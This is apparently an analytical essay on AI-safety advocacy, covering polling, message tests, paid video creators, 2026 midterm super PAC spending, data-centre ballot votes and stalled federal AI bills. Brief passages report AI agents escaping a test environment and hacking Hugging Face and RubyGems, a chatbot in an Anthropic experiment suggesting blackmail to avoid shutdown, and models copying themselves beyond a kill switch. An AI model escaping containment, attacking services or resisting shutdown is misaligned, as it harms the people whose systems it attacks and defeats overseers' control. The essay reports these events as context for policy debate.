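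Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were concerned. The gap is much wider on how serious the risks are. In late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed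 development, so a group that wants such standards has far less persuading to do than MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt.

The public worries more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The security specialists in IST's survey also put misuse first.

Few people bring up AI without prompting. Before the midterms, voters told Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war mattered most (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Pew's May report on the country's biggest problems featured healthcare costs, the deficit and inflation (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). When Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1% name AI, according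 to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Charbel, who wrote that essay, believes the salience of AI is rising fast from a very low start. The 1% may understate concern about AI, because someone who expects AI to take their job might answer "unemployment".

Pollsters rarely ask what people would do about AI, and people can easily say they would write to Congress without ever doing it. Almost 65,000 people signed FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence in its first months. Even if all of them were American adults, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of the adults who share the concern Quinnipiac measured. The comparison shows a large gap between agreement and action but doesn't explain it, because most of the others had probably never seen the statement.

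### Seismic's test of eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, and the campaign agency Blue State surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for Seismic, Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, reported the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They name no outside funder.

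The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, so they saw each message about three times. For each question, respondents thought about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and picked the most and least compelling messages. A message scores around zero if respondents pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

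| Theme | Result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across messages | Women; people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Below average | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below average | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, though still only fourth of six |

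Messages about mental health did worse than campaigners might expect after so much news about chatbots and suicide. This was largely due to one message about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average effect is about zero.

This kind of test is good at ranking messages, because people can't rate everything highly, but it doesn't measure how well any message works. One of the 18 had to come last even if all of them would have prompted people to make a phone call. Seismic had no control group and didn't check whether anyone later signed a petition, so there is no effect size to compare with other studies. People may also be poor judges of what would move them.

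People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the top theme, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. They point instead to Google, where searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the most prominent expert warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" did not rise from almost nothing until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides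 linked to chatbots.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a natural counterexample because it affected public opinion about nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI had caused no comparable disaster when Seismic ran its test.

By September 2026 the public had heard much more about AI risk. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July about pacing AI development. When Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral, the company's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), people outside the labs increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm rather than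 a thought experiment. Extinction messages might score better if Seismic repeated its test now. But Axios also notes that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics of AI safety groups raise a different objection, that talking about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

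Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, or to a control group that read nothing. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

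The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. These results are somewhat encouraging for MIRI, because people don't seem to reject the message altogether. But believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is much easier than acting on the belief, and Seismic's respondents were judging which messages would make them act.

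Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Extinction headlines also seemed to make immediate harms look slightly more likely, but that effect didn't hold up either.

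The participants still considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of both about the same, which suggests that some of them hadn't really imagined what extinction would mean.

The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction distracts governments. Committees can hold only a limited number of hearings, so one issue could crowd out another even though citizens can worry about both. Critics who fear that Congress will neglect biased algorithms would need evidence of how Congress responds to such talk.

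### Tests from 2026

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke for about 13 minutes at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

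People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, and none of the 15 lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The figures suggest that a full hour of argument can persuade newcomers who are willing to listen. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and already put the risk at about 50%. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their answers to please the speaker, who was also one of the researchers.

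That summer the research firm Engagious tested a sequence of messages on people who hadn't chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

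In the first round, in late July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The warning had sounded speculative in July, but now it seemed real to conservatives as well. Trippenbach and colleagues would probably say that the new script gave participants the experience they had been missing.

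Participants supported specific measures more readily than "more regulation". The measures in the script were government testing, incident reports, kill switches, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more local say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A group with modest aims may therefore not need to convince voters that AI poses an extinction risk.

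Focus groups can show why a script fails, but they are too small and too carefully selected to show how many voters would respond. Engagious' summary omits the number of participants and the name of the funder. The firm also wrote a rival script that was optimistic about AI. Participants found it weak, but an AI company might have written a better one.

There is even less evidence on security framing. Conservatives in the focus groups were more worried than liberals about China getting American chips. Some conservative men objected that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This is encouraging for MIRI because it suggests fear of China can lead voters to support a treaty as well as a race. Still, no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned voters to a message about racing China or one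 about losing control.

### How much can persuasion achieve?

Deep canvassing is a useful yardstick from political science. A deep canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories about the issue, whereas an ordinary canvasser recites arguments. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested this method in three field experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. Ten foundations, including the Gill Foundation and the James Irvine Foundation, paid for the work.

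The conversations about immigration shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the shift lasted at least four months. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's attitudes are, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales. Conversations about transgender people shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations in an experiment where canvassers spoke to people in person, and by 0.04 in another where they phoned.

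To see what 0.08 amounts to, suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and that people above some point on it support a policy. If a share *p* supports it at first, and everyone then moves by *d* standard deviations, the new share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *d*),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. With *d* = 0.08, support would rise from 50% to about 53%, or from 10% to about 11.5%. Each canvasser spoke to about 30 people, so on this reckoning each would have won over about one.

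In his essay, Charbel cites the 0.08 figure to argue that a single conversation with an official will achieve almost nothing. He attributes it to ten-minute conversations, but that length comes from an earlier experiment by the same two researchers. He also leaves out their most awkward result for safety groups, given that most messages about AI risk are arguments. Canvassers who used only arguments about immigration, without exchanging stories, had no detectable effect.

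People may be easier to persuade about AI than about immigration. They have argued about immigration for decades, and many see their opinion on it as part of who they are, while most have thought much less about superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised one belief by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Assuming a standard deviation of about one point, that is roughly three times the effect of deep canvassing. But they measured the change in the same survey in which people read the headlines, and such effects often fade within days, so the result is no reason to expect a cinema advert to do as well as a good conversation.

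### Paying people who already have an audience

A popular video reaches millions of people while a canvasser reaches dozens, so the video may be effective enough even if it influences each person much less. Several groups now pay content creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, at the end of the eight-week Frame Fellowship, which supports experienced creators. This class had about a dozen, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

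FLI has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsors videos on established channels. Its own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow received 1.8 million.

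If half of those 1.8 million viewers already agreed with ControlAI, and the episode had only a tenth of the effect of deep canvassing, it would have won over nearly 6,000 people, far more than a team of canvassers could in a month. But those assumptions are invented, and some views come from repeat viewers or people who didn't watch to the end. The groups can count views easily, but they can't learn from the count whether anyone changed their mind, remembered the message a month later or wrote to Congress. ControlAI could find out by surveying similar viewers who had and hadn't seen a sponsored episode.

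Creators who are paid by the view also have a reason to make AI sound more dangerous. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from the company's paper, and then it received 10 million views. Such a title may attract viewers who would never read the paper, but it is also easy for critics to attack. The industry's supporters already complain about "doomers", and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory language from doomers after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home.

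ControlAI and FLI both told the newspaper about their work with creators, but the article doesn't include the price of any video or the names of the Frame Fellowship's funders. Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress drew complaints about hidden influence, so groups would be wise to publish this information and state clearly in every paid video who paid for it.

Green accepted sponsorship but doesn't seem to have adopted his sponsor's opinion. He told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously. Viewers can see this independence, which may make him a better messenger than a committed campaigner. Creators can also reach people whom safety groups normally miss. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly talks about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in Britain, East Africa and the African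 diaspora.

### Starting from familiar harms

Oganah's approach has an advantage because people already care about their jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers feared in September 2026 that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Seismic's earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

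Seismic also sorted that survey's respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and the world. Two groups looked especially promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly, fear for their own jobs and often take part in protests. "World Guardians" are older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about themselves. A safety organization could talk to the first group about jobs and to the second about the world their grandchildren will live in.

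Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about familiar harms will lead to rules that also prevent catastrophes. A legislature that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide could require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers to look for signs that a model was escaping human control. Separate campaigns about clean air, wildlife and energy eventually merged in a similar way into one political cause, the environment.

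But voters worried about chatbots and children may be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and add that symbolic measures could calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger dangers. Charbel reports that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at a recent G7 meeting, while the ministers' declaration left out loss of control.

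*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that about seven in ten Americans oppose building a data centre for AI in their area, and 48% are strongly opposed. Few causes in AI policy arouse such strong feelings. But blocking a data centre may only move it to another town, and a company could satisfy many residents by promising quieter fans and lower power bills while still training the same model. Workers who fear for their jobs might likewise accept retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which makes an AI system easier to control.

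A safety group can reduce this risk by talking about harms that have the same cause as the one it fears most. One commenter on Charbel's essay suggested telling people who worry about racist AI that the companies couldn't reliably prevent it even if they wanted to. The same applies to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself despite its developer's instructions. Someone who understands why the company failed is already thinking about control, and can see why a more powerful system might be more dangerous. This explanation doesn't fit higher power bills or lost jobs, since an AI that obeys its owner perfectly can still cause both.

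## Does public concern turn into law?

A safety group that pays for videos or cinema adverts is counting on officials to follow public opinion. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much officials do so, and the 2026 midterms gave both sides new evidence about AI.

### When do officials follow the public?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave a famously pessimistic answer in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 asking Americans about proposed policy changes, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated what middle-income and affluent people wanted and which side the most powerful interest groups took. After accounting for the affluent and the interest groups, they found that the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. Even changes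 that 80% of the public wanted were adopted only about 43% of the time.

Critics of Gilens and Page replied that the rich and the middle class rarely disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups agreed about nine times in ten. On the 185 questions where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Such an even split is far from oligarchy, though a defender of Gilens and Page could say that ordinary voters mostly win when richer people happen to agree with them. The reply also doesn't dispute the finding on interest groups, and AI companies are a wealthy interest group.

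Paul Burstein reviewed thirty studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had measured. The effect was stronger on issues the public cared about more. He also warned that researchers tend to study issues people already care about, so that share is probably too high for obscure ones.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why public attention should matter so much. Culpepper studied how governments in Europe and Japan wrote the rules on company takeovers. Most voters ignore takeover law, so a politician gains little by mastering it and tends to rely on managers, who know the subject and can afford to lobby on it for years. Business reporters rely on them too. When an issue such as executive pay becomes front-page news, managers' expertise helps them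 much less, because politicians can now win votes by opposing them.

If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do best when few people are paying attention. In May 2025, for example, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and at least one member who voted for the bill said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. By July, governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners were publicly fighting the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

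### Five million tweets about AI

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, who also ran the email experiment on state legislators, looked more directly for public influence on AI policy. He collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to find messages about innovation and the economy, ethics (including bias, rights and safety), and competition with China. A message could count in more than one category.

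He then counted messages by week and tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. Two series that both rise over time will seem related even if neither affects the other, so he used an ARIMA model, which removes trends and the tendency of one week to resemble the last. The table shows how much Congress's posting about AI changed when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but ordinary increase. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this big if there were no real effect.

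| Subject of the messages | Extra messages from Congress per week | Change from the average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | +22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | +20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | +13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | +4% | 0.733 |

Messages from Congress had far less effect on the public, about 2%. Schiff checked the order of events with a second method, vector autoregression, which predicts each group's messages from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. The public again seemed to lead Congress and accounted for 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress posted about AI.

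Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about AI's economic side, which would be bad news for safety groups. The table doesn't quite establish this. The effects for innovation and ethics differ by 0.2 messages a week. If the two estimates are independent, the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The study supports the weaker claim that economic messages clearly have influence, while leaving open whether ethical messages do too.

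People who put "#AI" in a tweet are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, since many of them work in technology. And members of Congress can tweet about AI without passing a law on it. Schiff cautions against reading the results as cause and effect, because an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet about AI in the same week.

Another of his findings is consistent with the insider approach. In three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the share of the public's rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Ordinary Twitter users probably didn't cause the change in Congress. Academics, campaigners and journalists are more likely causes, and ethics took up a large and growing share of the newspaper's AI coverage throughout.

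All this happened when AI was a minor subject. By 2026 it had its own super PACs.

### How much did the super PACs spend?

Published totals for midterm spending range from $72 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. The largest covers cryptocurrency and AI money together. On election day, researcher Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) put the two industries' federal spending at $250 million, including $170.5 million from crypto. That leaves $79.5 million for AI, close to the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, took from White's tracker. Gage's count of $72.3 million may have stopped earlier or covered fewer groups.

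By August, more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had also gone into state races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). That brought combined federal and state spending to roughly $100 million. Fundraising totals are higher. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, said in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

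The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. On the other side, Public First depended heavily on the AI company Anthropic. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February, half of its eventual $40 million, and said that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million himself.

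*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred spending its gift on elections. The condition probably mattered less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a non-profit's educational work, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action had passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one quarter.

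A safety group might reasonably accept this help, since nobody else was offering as much. Axios found that safety-focused groups had raised far less than the industry, and Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, had less than $400,000 in July. But the help makes it easy to describe AI regulation as a quarrel between two companies, which is roughly how White described it to WYSU. MIRI also wants the company providing the help to stop building its main product.

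### What did the money buy?

The two networks opposed each other in only one big race, the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million attacking him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the law.

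Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it targeted, but the winner also supported the law it disliked. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that the group did not publicly celebrate. According to an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode AI, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told a reporter that it was unlikely to attack another candidate so heavily. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost, so both groups might have been better off not spending the money.

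After that, the industry mostly avoided contested races. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The networks preferred candidates who were almost certain to win, which inflates their win rates. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu credits Leading the Future with 25 primary winners out of 28 candidates, with two still to face voters. Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92% in the midterms. But White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

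The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. Most of that money was crypto's, including $64 million in Ohio alone. The AI spending in those races looks like this:

| Race | AI group | What it spent | Did it get its way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1–4.8 million for a Republican | No |
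| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for a Republican | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against the same Republican | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against a Republican | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for a Republican | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for a Republican | No |
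| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million for a Republican | No |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for a Republican | No |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for a Republican | No |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for a Republican | No |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group whose Kansas advert promoted AI and warned against left-wing politicians who would regulate it. Public First and Guardrails Alliance won three of their four races here, while the other two groups lost all six of theirs. Party explains nearly all the results in the table, so they are weak evidence that voters rewarded the safety side. In every race a group lost, it had backed a Republican, in a year when Republicans did terribly. In two of the three races won, the group had opposed a Republican.

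The adverts fit Culpepper's theory better than the results do. The Tech Oversight Project, which monitors the technology industry, had collected more than 175 adverts from AI super PACs by August, and most didn't discuss AI. The industry would presumably have mentioned AI if it thought voters were on its side. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan.

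### Was it a data-centre election?

Local ballot results were much clearer. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 ballot contests in ten states concerned data centres on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio. The side opposed to building won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The one exception was a review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota. Several Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

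Here public concern became law overnight without going through legislators, though some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. The 40 wins out of 41 don't show how towns elsewhere would vote, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if residents are already angry. Still, the anger crossed party lines, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

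The effect of data centres on the national result is less clear. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But only 3% named them as the country's most important issue in an NBC poll before the election. When the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked people after the election what had driven their votes, AI came last with 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

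These figures are compatible because a person can call data centres a major factor and say the same of five other things. When people had to choose, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The categories also overlap. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that people dislike data centres mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, so some of the anger would show up in polls as concern about the cost of living.

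A better test is whether concern changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and voted Republican anyway. Democrats who put data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to attack. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult seats were more willing to run such adverts.

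Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim, using its own scores of every member of Congress on AI policy. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning, 13 were "boosters" of AI. This means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. The list also includes Tom Kean Jr., whom the Center for AI Policy had once endorsed and who had pressed AI companies about their security commitments.

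Politicians seem to have taken public concern about AI more seriously than the polls justify. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard lines on data centres. Greg Abbott, who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, who won in Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Representative Bill Foster said AI was consistently among the top issues his constituents raised. Politicians can respond only to the opinion they perceive, so a noisy town meeting may influence them more than a survey in which 1% of respondents mention AI.

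Loss of control of AI hardly appears among these public concerns. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would wipe out the careers they were training for. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Mamo thought voters were angry because "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", but their concern was about control over their own lives, not over AI.

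When Buchanan asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This gives legislators public support for acting but doesn't show which law voters want, since a moratorium on data centres, a tax on automation and a licensing law for superintelligence would all count as a crackdown.

### Did events do more than advocates?

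Voters had little to do with the year's most important federal decisions on AI safety. Anthropic's Mythos model led to the White House's June order, a report from Amazon led to the restrictions on Fable, and no public campaign preceded either decision.

For seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, no serious safety bill appeared in the Senate, although members were away for much of August. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". By 10 September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

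Cruz's role is surprising because two years earlier he had accused RAND and its funders of improper influence over Biden's AI order. One resignation seems to have influenced him more than years of insider work, which had, if anything, made him hostile.

The same week, Anthropic said it had stopped several efforts by scientists that could have produced biological weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The public learned of the first attack only in September. That delay and the second attack were together probably the best argument yet for compulsory incident reporting.

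However, AI companies were lobbying too. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", and the Senate talks became serious that same week. This is consistent with Gilens and Page's finding that business groups have much more influence on US policy than average citizens do. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack, so public pressure over it can't explain much of the senators' urgency.

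The effects of events and advocacy are also hard to separate. When an agent hacks a website, lawmakers could blame careless engineers or poor passwords, or see one of the first signs of losing control of AI, and somebody has to explain to them why the last interpretation is plausible. Senator Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues from both parties with the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the attack. ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy had between them already held hundreds of meetings with congressional offices. Some aides probably took Coxon seriously in September because they had heard a similar argument the year before, but nobody can say how many.

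Some critics thought the reaction was far too strong. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and wanted the government to enforce existing laws. They were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Amodei had just published an essay asking the industry to slow down and suggesting that the largest firms should be free to coordinate. A company rapidly spending its investors' money might want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety, and an agreement among the market leaders could shut out smaller rivals.

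Safety groups should take the second point seriously, because a law written in a hurry with the companies' help could protect the companies more than anyone else. The first point is weaker. Existing law can punish a company after its agents break into computers, and Persily thought liability law could deal with some specific harms. But he considered it inadequate for an existential risk, where there might be nobody left to sue.

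### What happened to the bills?

ARI's coalition sent its letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, six days after news of the talks broke. The twenty signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. More than half of the signatories weren't AI safety groups in the narrow sense. They included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which work mostly on consumer protection, elections, corporate power and family life. The coalition mentioned extra rules on children's chatbots but left them out of its minimum demands, even though some signatories had first become involved in AI because of child safety.

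Coalitions like this take time to build, but groups that had already worked together against the 2025 moratorium could agree on a letter within days. Agreeing on a law is much harder, and the Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month.

A "kill switch", a reliable way to shut a model down, looked more achievable. After Coxon's resignation, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, repeated that federal safety law should require one, and the AI Kill Switch Act would do so. Some Republicans, including Representative Moran, also support a shutdown requirement, as did participants in the Engagious focus groups. An earlier version failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and neither of the AI safety bills he signed in 2026 includes one. A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

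Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence went much further and so had less chance of passing. Neither his bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law by early December 2026, and nor had anything from the Senate talks. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The new Congress may be more receptive. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, if they won the chamber. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. The main obstacle was other Democrats on committees that already oversee AI, who may not want to give up that role.

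### Does a crisis need a bill that is already written?

Many people who study lawmaking would have expected Congress to stall. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a major law usually needs a problem people have noticed, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment at the same time. A crisis can get a problem noticed and sometimes create the political moment, but it can't supply the proposal, which experts and legislators may need years to work out and win support for. The chance soon passes, so anyone who starts drafting after the disaster is likely to be too late.

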